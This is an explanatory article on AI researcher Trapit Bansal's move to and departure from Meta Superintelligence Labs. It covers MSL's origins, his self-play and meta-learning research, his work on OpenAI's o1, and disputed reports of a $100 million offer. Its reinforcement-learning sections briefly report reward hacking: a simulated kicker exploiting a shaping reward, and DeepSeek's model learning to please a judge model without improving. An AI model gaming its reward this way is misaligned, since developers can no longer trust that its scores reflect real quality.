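# Trapit Bansal's departure from Meta Superintelligence Labs

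## What Meta Superintelligence Labs is and why Meta created it

Trapit Bansal, an AI researcher who had worked on OpenAI's first reasoning model, left Meta Superintelligence Labs in November 2026 after 16 months there.

Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL) is the AI research and model-building division of Meta, the company behind Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, announced it on 30 June 2025, after Meta's own models had fallen short of his hopes that spring. He staffed its core with researchers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the companies Meta was trying to catch up with, and Bansal was among the first of them.

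### Language models, reinforcement learning and reasoning models

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. In pre-training, developers run an enormous amount of writing through the program and slightly adjust a very large set of numbers in it after each guess, so that later guesses improve. Post-training then turns this text predictor into a model that answers questions and follows instructions. In an interview published in Chinese in 虎嗅网's *Meta首席AI官Alexandr Wang披露Muse内幕* (2026), Alexandr Wang, who runs MSL, described the sequence as technical systems, then data, then pre-training, then post-training, which has its own systems. He said the whole process takes many months. A lab starting from scratch therefore has no model to release for some time. MSL released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026, a little over nine months after the division was founded.

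Reinforcement learning is training in which a model tries things, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. For a mathematics problem with a known answer, the model writes many solutions, a checker marks which ones reach the right result, and the adjustment favours whatever those solutions had in common. Nobody has to write an example solution for the model to copy. The method needs a score that reflects what the developers want, which is easier to find for mathematics or programming than for tasks such as giving advice.

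A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it gives an answer. Reinforcement learning suits this kind of training well because it can score the final answer alone and still strengthen the steps that led there. Each answer takes more computing, since the model writes a good deal of text first. OpenAI's first reasoning model was o1, and TechCrunch's *Meta hires key OpenAI researcher to work on AI reasoning models* notes that OpenAI listed Bansal as a foundational contributor to it.

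### Meta in the spring of 2025

Meta released the first of its Llama language models in February 2023 and the fourth generation in April 2025. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) calls the reception of Llama 4 lukewarm. In spring 2025, Zuckerberg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that almost a billion people a month were using Meta AI, the company's assistant. He also told Patel that Meta had so far launched only the first version of Llama 4.

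Meta planned to release more models, most importantly a much larger one codenamed Behemoth. In May 2025, Business Insider reported that Meta was delaying Behemoth. Meta's leaders had doubts about its capabilities, and the delay led Zuckerberg to become much more closely involved in the company's AI work.

Meta was also behind on reasoning models. OpenAI had released o1 in 2024 and other developers had followed with their own, while the Llama 4 models that Meta released in April still answered without a long chain of thought. According to TechCrunch, Meta hired Bansal to work on reasoning models. A year after Llama 4, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* presented Muse Spark as a reasoning model.

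In a September 2026 interview, Zuckerberg called the period after Llama 4 the most frightening moment, because he had believed Meta was on track and it was not, according to *扎克伯格谈Muse*, 龙's summary for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. He blamed the way he had built the team. He had organised it like the groups behind Instagram's recommendations or Meta's advertising system, with hundreds or even thousands of people working in parallel, but he said training a language model takes a small group that works closely together.

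Another explanation available at the time was that Meta had fallen behind because the people who knew how to do the work had left. Business Insider found that only three of the 14 authors credited on the 2023 paper that introduced Llama were still at Meta. Two of the others, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, had co-founded Mistral, a Paris company that competes with Meta in open models. These departures do not prove the explanation, since Meta released Llama 3 after some of those authors had left. But the two explanations call for different remedies. If the team was too big and too loosely organized, Meta needed a smaller one, but if Meta could not keep its researchers, hiring new ones would help only for as long as they stayed.

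Zuckerberg also gave his account with some hindsight, a few weeks after the launch of Muse, the personal assistant that MSL built. Muse had gained millions of users by then, which made it easy for him to say that the old structure had failed and the new one had worked.

### The Scale AI deal and the memo of 30 June

In April 2025, shortly after the Llama 4 release, Zuckerberg sent Wang a WhatsApp message asking if he had time for a call. Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which he had co-founded. The company supplies AI developers with labeled data for training and testing their models. The two men had met through other people and spoke only about once every six months, as Wang recounts in 龙's *Alexandr Wang谈打造Muse*.

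Zuckerberg remembers them talking for 44 minutes. Within two days, Wang had written him a long memo on what he would do in Zuckerberg's position. Witman reports the memo's two main principles from an October 2026 podcast on which Zuckerberg and Wang both appeared. The principles were "talent density", meaning that a lab needs few people if they are very good, and a willingness to start again from nothing. Zuckerberg was prepared to rebuild the team, and he wanted someone who could persuade the best researchers to leave their labs.

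More calls followed, and for some time Wang did not know where they were leading. Once the two sides began to negotiate terms, they finished within five or six weeks. In June 2025, Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI for a 49% stake, which valued the company at about $29 billion. Scale remained an independent business, and Wang moved to Meta with a few of its core people. The stake carried no voting rights, and Meta's immediate gain was Wang. Zuckerberg had also tried to buy Safe Superintelligence, but its co-founder Ilya Sutskever refused. He had discussed buying two other start-ups, Thinking Machines Lab and Perplexity, but the talks did not produce agreement on price and strategy.

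The choice of Wang was open to doubt. On 10 June, just after news of the planned lab came out, Fortune (2025) called the plan a bold bid for relevance and "far from a slam dunk". Wang was 28 and had dropped out of MIT. In *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta's entire AI org*, the Fortune reporter Goldman (2025) pointed out that he was not a computer scientist and that Meta's many AI scientists, a good number of whom had already left, might not take well to him. This objection matters less for recruiting, which was a large part of the job Zuckerberg had in mind, than for the daily running of a research lab.

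On 30 June 2025, Zuckerberg announced the division in an internal memo that Fortune obtained. He wrote that "developing superintelligence is coming into sight" and that he would do what it took for Meta to lead. He appointed Wang as Meta's first chief AI officer. Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of the software site GitHub, would lead MSL with Wang and take charge of AI products and applied research. Zuckerberg also named eleven researchers who had joined from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including Bansal.

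By then rumours of $100 million pay offers were circulating. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, compared the loss of his colleagues to a burglary, and OpenAI began to revise its own pay. Meta could afford to compete because its advertising income, which Goldman put at more than $40 billion a quarter, was enough to fund an AI effort that earned nothing for years.

Meta is spending far more on computing than it did on the Scale deal. Its capital spending was $72.2 billion in 2025, and it expects to spend between $130 billion and $145 billion in 2026. Zuckerberg recalled that late in 2025, before anyone had seen the new models, he asked Wang whether he was sure the plan would work, given a commitment that Zuckerberg put, off the cuff, at $100 billion or $200 billion. At a gathering of executives in Hawaii, Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, took Wang aside several times to tell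 him that a bad model would be, in the words Witman quotes, "very, very bad in financial terms". Because so much money depended on one model, a few dozen researchers who could improve it were worth a great deal to Meta, regardless of what researchers had been paid before.

### What Meta means by "personal superintelligence"

Superintelligence has no agreed definition, but it usually means an intelligence that far surpasses people in virtually every field, including scientific creativity and social skill. It goes beyond artificial general intelligence, a vague term for a system that matches people across a wide range of work. In June 2025 Fortune observed that the pursuit of superintelligence, which would once have sounded like science fiction, had become a common way for AI companies to attract talent. The term helped Meta recruit too. Bansal's announcement of his move, which American Bazaar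 (2025) quotes, ended "Superintelligence is now in sight", almost the same phrase that Zuckerberg used in his memo.

In his memo, Zuckerberg promised "personal superintelligence for everyone". The word "personal" shifts the emphasis to who directs the system and for what ends. In a July 2025 note quoted in Fortune (2025), he wrote of putting this power in people's hands, for them to direct towards what they value in their own lives. Wang recalls that he and Friedman helped Zuckerberg write a memo on the subject that summer. In the interview in 虎嗅网, he said their central question was how to build powerful AI that makes everybody's life better. Meta has not specified how capable a system must be to count as superintelligence.

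Meta also had a commercial reason to focus on personal AI. In 2025 Anthropic led in programming, and much of the industry considered coding agents, programs that carry out software tasks on their own, the most important application. Wang told Zuckerberg that Meta was a different sort of company. People come to Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook for their interests and their friends, and 龙 says those products reach 3.5 billion people a day. Wang concluded that Meta should build AI for private life and leave work and code to others. Zuckerberg gave a related reason for training models instead of renting someone else's. In an October 2026 conversation transcribed in *Muse Wonder* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), he argued that Meta's products need a particular mix of skills, such as a good understanding of images and video, so Meta trains its models from end to end to be personal agents.

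In practice, "personal superintelligence" has come to mean a very capable assistant that knows its user and acts for them. Meta presents it as a goal it is still working toward. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026), which introduced the division's most capable models that October, describes them as "a major leap toward personal superintelligence". Wang still used "superintelligence" in its older, larger sense in November 2026, when he warned that it could strip people of control over their future or even end in human extinction.

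### How Meta organised the division

The memo of 30 June placed nearly all of Meta's existing AI work under MSL, including the teams behind its foundation models and AI products, and FAIR, the research group Meta set up in 2013 under the computer scientist Yann LeCun. FAIR had built PyTorch, a programming toolkit that much of the field, including OpenAI, relies on. Zuckerberg also added to MSL "a new lab focused on developing the next generation of our models". This became TBD Lab, which is led by Wang and builds Meta's most capable models.

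MSL had about 3,000 employees in 2025, but TBD Lab was tiny and Meta kept it apart from the rest. Sources' *I saw Meta's new AI lab* describes a small unit next to Zuckerberg's desk, in an area that required a special badge, with Wang, Friedman, the investor Daniel Gross and a couple of dozen researchers. Wang's principle of talent density therefore applied only to TBD Lab, while the rest of the division stayed as large as before. TBD Lab later grew, and by October 2026 more than 200 researchers reported directly to Wang, who prefers as few layers of management as possible.

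Fortune cites a 2011 study of Wall Street research teams in *Organization Science*, which found that beyond a certain point, adding more high performers made a team's results slightly worse. The effect was small and the study covered stock analysts rather than people who build AI models, so it is at most a reason for caution about filling MSL with stars.

Several of Meta's established leaders lost standing under the new arrangement. Wang reported directly to Zuckerberg, so Chris Cox, the chief product officer, no longer oversaw generative AI. LeCun remained chief AI scientist but now reported to Wang. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who had led the work on Llama earlier in the year, was not given a team. The Financial Times' *Zuckerberg's AI hires disrupt Meta with swift exits and threats to leave* describes these changes and includes Meta's reply that Cox "remains heavily involved" in its AI efforts. LeCun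 left in November 2025 to start a company. The Decoder (2025) cites another Financial Times report, of tension between Zuckerberg and Wang because Zuckerberg wanted to move faster, which Meta flatly denied.

Within two months of the founding Meta was rearranging the division again. Goldman (2025), in *Meta wants to speed its race to 'superintelligence'*, covered the August reshuffle, which left MSL with four groups:

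- TBD Lab, under Wang, for the large language models
- FAIR, for longer-range research
- Products and Applied Research, under Friedman, for bringing the models into things people use
- MSL Infra, for the computing systems on which the rest depend

The same month, Meta told managers it was pausing hiring across all MSL teams, except for roles it considered critical to the business.

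## Bansal's research before Meta: adaptation, competition between agents, and OpenAI's o1

Bansal had done research for more than ten years before he joined Meta, much of it on training models by trial and error and on teaching them new tasks from very little data. He published on both topics as a doctoral student, well before OpenAI released a reasoning model.

### Education and internships

According to American Bazaar, Bansal earned a degree in mathematics and statistics at the Indian Institute of Technology in Kanpur and later completed a PhD in computer science at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. In between, he worked at the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. Webis' *Trapit Bansal*, a partial list of his publications, includes a 2014 paper on detecting specific comments on news sites and blogs, written with Chiranjib Bhattacharyya, a professor at the institute.

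In 2017, Bansal interned at OpenAI while a PhD student. The internship led to two papers. Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI co-founder whose later company Zuckerberg tried to buy, co-authored both.

### Training simulated bodies against each other

By 2017, researchers could teach a simulated body to walk by rewarding it for moving forward. Harder skills seemed to need more complicated environments, which people had to build by hand. In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) kept the environment simple and added a second learner. The game gets harder as the opponent improves, and if both sides improve at a similar rate, each keeps facing a challenge near its own level. When a model trains against copies of itself, researchers call this self-play.

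Self-play had already worked in backgammon and Go. Bansal and colleagues wanted to know if it would also work for bodies that have to balance and move. They used a four-legged "ant" with eight motorised joints and a humanoid with 17. A neural network read the body's joint angles and speeds, the forces acting on it and the opponent's position, and put out a force for each joint. There were four games:

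- Run to Goal: the agents start face to face, and each tries to be first to a goal on the far side.
- You Shall Not Pass: one agent runs for the goal while the other tries to block it and stay on its feet.
- Sumo: each agent tries to knock the other down or push it out of a round ring.
- Kick and Defend: a penalty shoot-out with one kicker and one keeper.

An agent received 1,000 points for winning and lost 1,000 for losing. In sumo, both agents also lost 1,000 points for a draw, so stalling was as bad as losing. A blocker that stopped its opponent but had fallen over received no points.

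These points arrive only when the game ends, which makes learning hard at the start. An untrained humanoid cannot even stand, so it almost never wins by accident and has no success to learn from. Bansal and colleagues therefore added a temporary reward for basics such as standing and moving forward. The reward at step t was

r(t) = α(t) · s(t) + (1 − α(t)) · R(t)

where s(t) is the temporary reward and R(t) is the result of the game, which is zero until the last step. The weight α(t) fell steadily to zero over the first 10–15% or so of training, and from then on only the result counted.

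They tested whether phasing out the temporary reward mattered. Agents that kept receiving it throughout clearly lost to the others over hundreds of games. In sumo, these agents had learned to stand up and move to the middle of the ring. One kicker had learned to carry the ball towards the goal with its body, which earned points for progress but was easy for a good keeper to stop. Rewarding only the result made learning harder, but it left the agents no easier goal to pursue.

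The other difficulty was choosing the opponent. Bansal and colleagues got much better results by drawing it at random from saved past versions of the other agent than by using the latest version. When they used the latest version, one side got ahead early and the other never recovered. Random selection also kept an agent from forgetting how to beat an old strategy while it was learning to beat a new one.

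To test how old the training opponents should be, Bansal and colleagues drew them at random from versions between δv and v, where v is the number of the latest version. If v is 1,000, then δ = 1 always gives version 1,000, δ = 0.5 gives any version from 500 to 1,000, and δ = 0 gives any version at all. They trained sumo agents with four values of δ and played them against each other. The humanoid trained against only the latest opponent won 25% of its games on average, compared with 63% for δ = 0.5 and 35% for the whole history. For the ant, the whole history was best, winning 50% of games compared with 34% for the latest opponent alone. They suspect the results differ because an untrained humanoid falls over within a few steps and so offers no practice, while even an untrained ant is an obstacle in a small ring.

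The agents developed skills that nobody had written a reward for. Humanoid blockers raised an arm to stop the runner, and runners learned to duck under it. Sumo humanoids took a stable stance and knocked opponents over with their heads. In one run, an agent learned to charge, and its opponent learned to step aside at the edge of the ring. Kickers moved quickly left and right near the ball to fool the keeper.

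Some of this carried over to a different task. Bansal and colleagues took an agent trained at sumo, removed its opponent and pushed it with simulated wind, which it had not encountered in training. In the weakest wind it stayed upright for an average of 372 steps, compared with 179 for an agent trained only to walk. In the strongest wind the averages were closer, at 123 and 95, and results varied a lot between trials.

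After very long training, agents became good at beating their particular opponent but worse against opponents from other runs, a weakness still familiar in reinforcement learning. Training a pool of three agents against each other helped the humanoid considerably but made little difference to the ant. All of this took place in simulation, where an agent can fall over millions of times without damage.

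### Meta-learning: training a model to adapt

Bansal's other main subject was meta-learning, or training a model to learn new tasks quickly. His work built on a method that Finn, Abbeel and Levine presented in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (2017).

Let θ stand for all the adjustable numbers in a model and L(θ) for its loss on a task, a measure of error that training tries to reduce. The gradient ∇L(θ) is the direction in which changing the numbers raises the loss fastest, so a step the opposite way lowers it. One step of training on a new task is then

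θ' = θ − α∇L(θ)

where α now sets the size of the step. This is the inner loop. The outer loop changes the starting point θ, and it does so by looking at many tasks and asking how large the loss is after the inner step:

minimise Σ Lᵢ(θ'ᵢ) over θ

Suppose a model has one number, θ = 3, and the loss on some task is (θ − 5)². The loss is 4 and the gradient is −4. With α = 0.1, the inner step moves θ to 3.4, where the loss is 2.56. The outer loop adjusts the starting θ to reduce the loss after this step, whereas ordinary training on many tasks would reduce the loss before it. The outer loop also measures the loss on examples the inner step has not used, so memorising the first few examples does not help. The best starting point may be mediocre at every task before the inner step, provided that a step or two from it leads to a low loss.

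*Continuous Adaptation via Meta-Learning in Nonstationary and Competitive Environments* (Al-Shedivat et al., 2017), with Bansal as second author, combined meta-learning with competition. The original meta-learning method adapts a model to a task and then tests it on the same task. In this paper, the inner step adapted the model using experience from one situation and the outer loop measured its loss in the next, so training favoured updates that prepared the model for changes.

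In one test, a six-legged robot gradually lost the use of two legs over seven episodes. The researchers trained on 12 of the 15 possible pairs of legs and kept three pairs for testing. The meta-learned agent started out worse than the agents it was compared with, as one might expect, since its starting point was chosen for how well it would perform after adapting. By the sixth and seventh episodes, it was moving much better than the others.

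Al-Shedivat and colleagues also built a sumo game in which an agent faced the same opponent for many rounds while the opponent kept improving. The agent had three episodes per round to adjust, although each of the opponent's improvements had taken 90 episodes of practice. In most cases, meta-learned agents raised their win rates within about 100 episodes, while the others often got worse. In a larger experiment, they had 1,050 agents with different bodies and learning methods compete over ten generations, removing losers and copying winners. Meta-learners came to dominate the population.

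The meta-learned agents had an advantage only when data was scarce. Given more than about 50 episodes per round, an agent could learn to compete with the opponent by continuing ordinary training, and the meta-learned agents gained almost nothing from the extra experience. They also took roughly ten times as long to train, and Al-Shedivat and colleagues thought the method was unlikely to work when rewards are rare.

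### Learning a language task from four examples

Back at Amherst, Bansal applied meta-learning to language. The standard model for such research was BERT, which Google had released in 2018. It has about 110 million parameters, very few by today's standards. Researchers adapted it to tasks such as telling positive reviews from negative ones by training it further, usually on thousands of labelled examples.

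In *Learning to Few-Shot Learn Across Diverse Natural Language Classification Tasks*, Bansal, Jha and McCallum (2019) wanted a model to learn a new classification task from as few as four examples per label. The original form of meta-learning required every task to have the same number of labels, but classifying reviews as positive or negative takes two labels, while classifying messages by emotion may take 13. People usually got around this by adding a new final layer, initially filled with random numbers, for each task, but four examples per label are very few to train a new layer on.

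Their method, LEOPARD, generates that layer from the examples. The model processes the few examples of a label, a small extra network converts each one into a set of numbers, and the average of these sets is the starting point for recognising that label. Further inner steps adjust both the new layer and the rest of the model. The outer loop trains the shared parts over many tasks.

The training tasks came mostly from GLUE, a standard collection of language tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another or whether two questions mean the same thing. The researchers then tested LEOPARD on 17 other tasks or subject areas, including sorting Amazon reviews by rating, recognising names in news text and classifying social media posts about airlines, disasters and politics. They repeated each test with ten different sets of examples because results from four examples depend heavily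 on which four are chosen.

On the 12 tasks of a kind not included in its training, LEOPARD averaged 45.99% accuracy with four examples per label, compared with 38.13% for plain BERT. The best competing method, a BERT trained on the same GLUE tasks in the ordinary way, reached 40.13%. Bansal and colleagues report a 14.6% improvement, which is relative to that method and amounts to just under six percentage points. Plain BERT was better than LEOPARD at identifying posts about disasters, and the ordinary multi-task models were better at judging whether one scientific statement follows from another, probably because several of the GLUE tasks used to train them involve the same skill.

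LEOPARD's problems came partly from having only eight labelled datasets to learn from. In *Self-Supervised Meta-Learning for Few-Shot Natural Language Classification Tasks*, Bansal, Jha and colleagues (2020) made about two million practice tasks from Wikipedia without human labelling. For each task, they chose two words, such as "Democratic" and "capital", collected sentences containing each, blanked the word out, and called the two groups 1 and 2. The model sees a couple of sentences from each group and must then place a new one, such as a sentence saying that New Delhi serves as the blank of India. Because the words are hidden and the numbering is random, the model cannot memorise the answer and has to work out from the examples what each group has in common.

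They trained one version on these tasks alone and another on an even mix of these and the labelled tasks. The average scores on the same 12 unfamiliar tasks were as follows:

| Examples per label | BERT | Wikipedia tasks only | LEOPARD | Mix of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 38.13% | 40.95% | 45.99% | 48.71% |
| 8 | 36.99% | 46.37% | 50.86% | 53.70% |
| 16 | 48.55% | 51.61% | 55.50% | 58.41% |
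| 32 | 55.30% | 56.23% | 57.02% | 60.81% |

The mix was best at every size, though its lead over BERT narrowed from about 11 points with four examples to under six with 32. Bansal and colleagues also found that LEOPARD's step sizes had held it back. The method learns one for each layer of the network, and with so few training tasks most had drifted towards zero, so the model had stopped adapting and was relying on what it had learned from the training tasks. With the Wikipedia tasks added, most of the step sizes stayed well above zero.

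These were real gains on small models, but the field soon took a different approach. The 2020 paper mentions parallel work at OpenAI, which had found that a very large language model could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, without an inner step. Large models made much of LEOPARD's method unnecessary. Bansal's earlier experience with reinforcement learning mattered more for what came next.

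### His part in o1

Bansal joined OpenAI as an employee in 2022. TechCrunch describes him as a key player in starting the company's work on reinforcement learning, alongside Sutskever. OpenAI was already doing reinforcement learning when he was an intern in 2017, so the description makes more sense if it refers to reinforcement learning for language models that reason, though TechCrunch does not say this. *Meta recruits top OpenAI talent to build new reasoning models* (Gülen, 2025) gives nearly the same account a day later, and American Bazaar credits its version to TechCrunch, so the claim probably rests on a single report.

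OpenAI's contributor page for o1 names 21 people as "Foundational Contributors" to the reasoning research, including Bansal, Sutskever and Shengjia Zhao. Zhao also went on to Meta. The page lists Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor among the leaders of that research, so four of the five people who wrote the 2017 paper on competing agents had a prominent part in o1. The page is good evidence that Bansal was involved early and made an important contribution, but it lists names alphabetically and doesn't describe what each person did, so it doesn't show which ideas were his. Some press profiles of Bansal mistakenly call the model "Q1".

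### How reinforcement learning trains a chain of thought

OpenAI has not published o1's algorithm. Its announcement of the model, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), says that large-scale reinforcement learning taught o1 to use its chain of thought productively, and that o1's results improved with more of this training and with more time to think about each question. The announcement gives no formula, training data or reward.

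The Chinese company DeepSeek published a comparable method in January 2025. The account below follows DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in particular its first model, R1-Zero, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone. OpenAI may do some or all of this differently.

Training starts from a pre-trained model, which is given a short instruction to write its reasoning before its answer. The model makes 16 attempts at each question. An attempt earns one reward for a correct final answer, or for code that passes its tests, and another for following the format.

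The next step is to compare each attempt with the others on the same question. If rᵢ is the reward of attempt i, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the rewards) / standard deviation of the rewards

An attempt's advantage is positive if it did better than the group's average and negative if it did worse. Suppose the question is 17 × 24, which is 408, and the model makes four attempts instead of 16. All four follow the format, so only the reward for a right answer matters.

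| Attempt | Reasoning | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, then adds | 408 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 2 | 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 58, then adds | 398 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 3 | 17 × 25 = 425, then subtracts 25 | 400 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 | Guesses with no working | 418 | 0 | −0.58 |

The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, which gives the figures in the last column. Training then makes the model more likely to write attempt 1 and less likely to write the others. Because a model writes text piece by piece, this slightly raises the chance of every choice in attempt 1, including splitting 24 into 20 and 4.

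Attempt 2 included the same sensible step but failed because of a later mistake. One question is not enough to tell the good step from the bad one. Over many thousands of questions, though, useful steps appear more often in right attempts than in wrong ones, so the adjustments favour them overall.

If all four attempts had been right, or all four wrong, every reward would have equalled the mean and every advantage would have been zero. The model therefore learns only from questions that it sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. Bansal's sumo agents also needed challenges of suitable difficulty and got them by fighting opponents near their own level, but for mathematics somebody has to find suitable questions.

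An adjustment that is too large can ruin the model, so the procedure limits its size. It divides the probability of an attempt under the adjusted model by its probability under the model that wrote it, then multiplies this ratio by the advantage. Once the ratio for a good attempt passes 1 + ε, raising it further has no benefit. With ε = 0.2, training would stop raising the probability of attempt 1 once that attempt had become 20% more likely. Bansal and colleagues had used the same limit, also with ε = 0.2, when they trained their sumo agents in 2017 with an algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization. DeepSeek's method is a simplified descendant of that algorithm. It replaces a learned estimate of how well the model should do with the average of the group.

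R1-Zero trained for 10,400 of these steps, each with 32 questions and a total of 512 attempts. Its average score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics exam for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also got much longer, although it was not rewarded for length, and it began to recheck its work and try other approaches. At one point in training, the word "wait" suddenly became much more common in its reasoning.

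R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and the model was weak at ordinary writing. For the finished model, R1, DeepSeek first trained on thousands of readable examples and then added a reward for sticking to one language, which made the reasoning clearer but slightly reduced performance. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek then had the model generate many answers, trained it on about 800,000 examples that combined the best answers with other material, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning.

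That last round also had to cover requests with no single right answer, so DeepSeek used a second model to judge how helpful the answers were. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that with too many steps, the model being trained learned to score well with the second model without getting better. DeepSeek used these rewards only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps. The kicker that carried its ball towards the goal had exploited a badly chosen reward in a similar way.

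All this had been public for about five months when Bansal left OpenAI in June 2025, so Meta could learn the basic algorithm without hiring him. Someone who had worked on o1 from the beginning would be more useful for what papers tend to leave out, such as which questions to train on, how to keep a long run stable and which promising ideas had already failed. These details can matter a great deal. DeepSeek found that a low ε threw away much of what the model could have learned, while a high one risked making training unstable. It settled on 10 for R1's first round, compared with 0.2 in 2017.

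But probably no single researcher had all of that knowledge. According to Kowatek's *Inside OpenAI’s quest to make AI do anything for you*, which reposts a TechCrunch feature, Zuckerberg recruited five of the o1 researchers. Together they brought Meta a good part of the team's experience, and Bansal's share is hard to separate from the rest.

### What o1 could do, and where reasoning models stand now

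OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024. On that year's AIME, its earlier model GPT-4o solved an average of 12% of the problems, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt per problem. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83%, and using a learned scoring function to choose among 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%. OpenAI said the 93% would have placed o1 among the top 500 students in the United States. The 74% is the fairest figure to compare with GPT-4o's score. R1-Zero's 77.9% suggests that a fairly simple method can reach about the same level, whatever method OpenAI used.

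o1 was less impressive where answers are harder to check. Human evaluators strongly preferred its early version, o1-preview, to GPT-4o for mathematics, programming and data analysis, but not for some writing tasks. ARC Prize, which runs a set of puzzles designed to test reasoning on unfamiliar problems, found only modest scores when it tried o1 on them in 2024.

Those results are now out of date. In May 2025, the month before Bansal left OpenAI, the company's o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the puzzles that had troubled o1, according to Chollet and colleagues' *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on the same test, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). In mathematics, reasoning models have gone from school competitions to open research problems.

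## The reported $100 million offer and how such pay packages work

No public source shows what Meta offered Bansal, what he accepted or what Meta paid him. The $100 million figure in many reports comes from a June 2025 remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about Meta's offers to OpenAI staff in general.

### Altman's remark and Meta's reply

Altman said on Uncapped, his younger brother Jack's podcast, that Meta had started making giant offers to a lot of people on his team, "like $100 million signing bonuses, more than that (in) compensation per year" (Lutz, 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg is determined to build an AI superteam*). Fortune (2025) reported the claim on 18 June.

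Altman's words, taken literally, described $100 million for joining and then more than $100 million every year. The technology writer M.G. Siegler found the yearly figure even harder to believe than the bonus. He thought Altman had probably confused the signing bonus with the value of the whole package, or had perhaps misspoken on purpose. That same week, two people told the newsletter Newcomer that Meta was offering experienced builders of generative AI models anything from $8 million over four years to $20 million a year. Even the top of that range comes to $80 million over four years, less than the signing bonus Altman described.

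At a meeting with employees later that month, Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, called Altman dishonest for implying that Meta was making such offers to everyone. "Look, you guys, the market's hot. It's not that hot," he said, according to a Verge report quoted in 9to5Mac's *Meta offered Apple’s head of foundation models more than $200M*. Bosworth said Meta was filling a small number of leadership roles and that the people who took them "do command a premium". According to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, which cites Wired, he also told employees that Meta had offered some new hires $100 million as total compensation, not as a signing bonus. He disputed how many people got such offers and what the money was for, but accepted that the sum was real. The Decoder's *Meta CTO confirms massive offers for top AI executives* (2025) gives the same interpretation.

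A later Chinese article, 智东西's *小扎7亿重金挖来，华人AI大牛要离职创业，探索对人类未来至关重要的事* (2026), attributes these internal remarks to Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman. That is probably a mistake, since the reports from the summer of 2025 name Bosworth. Stone separately rejected a Wired report of packages worth up to $300 million over four years, and he called the $1.5 billion that The Wall Street Journal reported for the researcher Andrew Tulloch "inaccurate and ridiculous".

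Lucas Beyer, whom Meta hired from OpenAI's Zurich office along with Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai, also denied the story. Several reports said the three had received a $100 million signing bonus. Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg* (2025) notes that Beyer called this "fake news". Like Bosworth's, his denial was about a signing bonus and doesn't settle how much the three stood to earn in total.

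Wired gave another version, without naming a source, in which $100 million was the first year's pay in some larger deals that ran for several years. By early July 2025, the $100 million figure could mean a bonus, a year's pay or the total for several years.

### How the figure came to be Bansal's

*Will Indian AI Researcher Trapit Bansal Earn ₹800 Crore After Leaving OpenAI* (Kanchwala, 2025) appears to be the first report to connect the sum with Bansal. The Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper, published it on 1 July 2025, just after he announced his move. Kanchwala wrote that his appointment had set off speculation about an offer of close to 800 crore (8 billion) rupees. The evidence was Altman's general remark and talk on social media. The article presented the sum as a question and included the denials by Bosworth and Beyer.

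Other outlets soon dropped the question mark:

- On 3 July, Business Today's *IIT Grad Trapit Bansal Bags $100M Offer From Meta* (2025) called the sum one of the most lucrative joining bonuses in the history of tech, with a "reportedly" but no source.
- The same day, NDTV's *$100 Million To Quit OpenAI For Meta?* (2025) cited unnamed reports, themselves based on Altman's comments, that Bansal was among those offered a $100 million joining bonus.
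- On 4 July, the Nepali outlet eKantipur's *IIT Kanpur's Tripit Bansal joins Meta with $100 million 'signing amount'* (2025) stated the bonus as fact. In its machine-translated English text, Altman even mentions Bansal by name.
- On 14 July, India.com's *Rs 8000000000 salary to Trapit Bansal, Rs 16700000000 salary to…* (2025) turned the bonus into a salary in the headline and a "salary package" in the text.
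- On 17 July, NDTV's *Rs 2,400 Crore For Two AI Engineers* (2025) had Meta itself unveiling the package.

Altman named nobody in the quoted remark, which he made before Bansal's move became public. By Newcomer's account, he was boasting that the offers had failed. The remark is therefore poor evidence of what Meta agreed with someone who did join. Axios reported in August that Meta would not comment on what it paid its recruits.

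The rupee figure also suggests that the outlets were repeating one another. The Free Press Journal converted $100 million into about 835 crore, then rounded it to 800 crore, which at the same rate is about $96 million. Later articles kept the 800 crore but still equated it with $100 million. Someone who knew the contract would have had no reason to round the figure this way.

New India Abroad's *IIT alumnus Trapit Bansal joins Meta's Superintelligence Lab* described the sum as unconfirmed. Axios' August list of recruits gave reported figures for several people, but only career details for Bansal. A year later, 智东西 made the same guess about Jiahui Yu, another of the eleven researchers in Zuckerberg's memo, reasoning that Yu, as a key figure at the lab, was very likely one of those who got $100 million.

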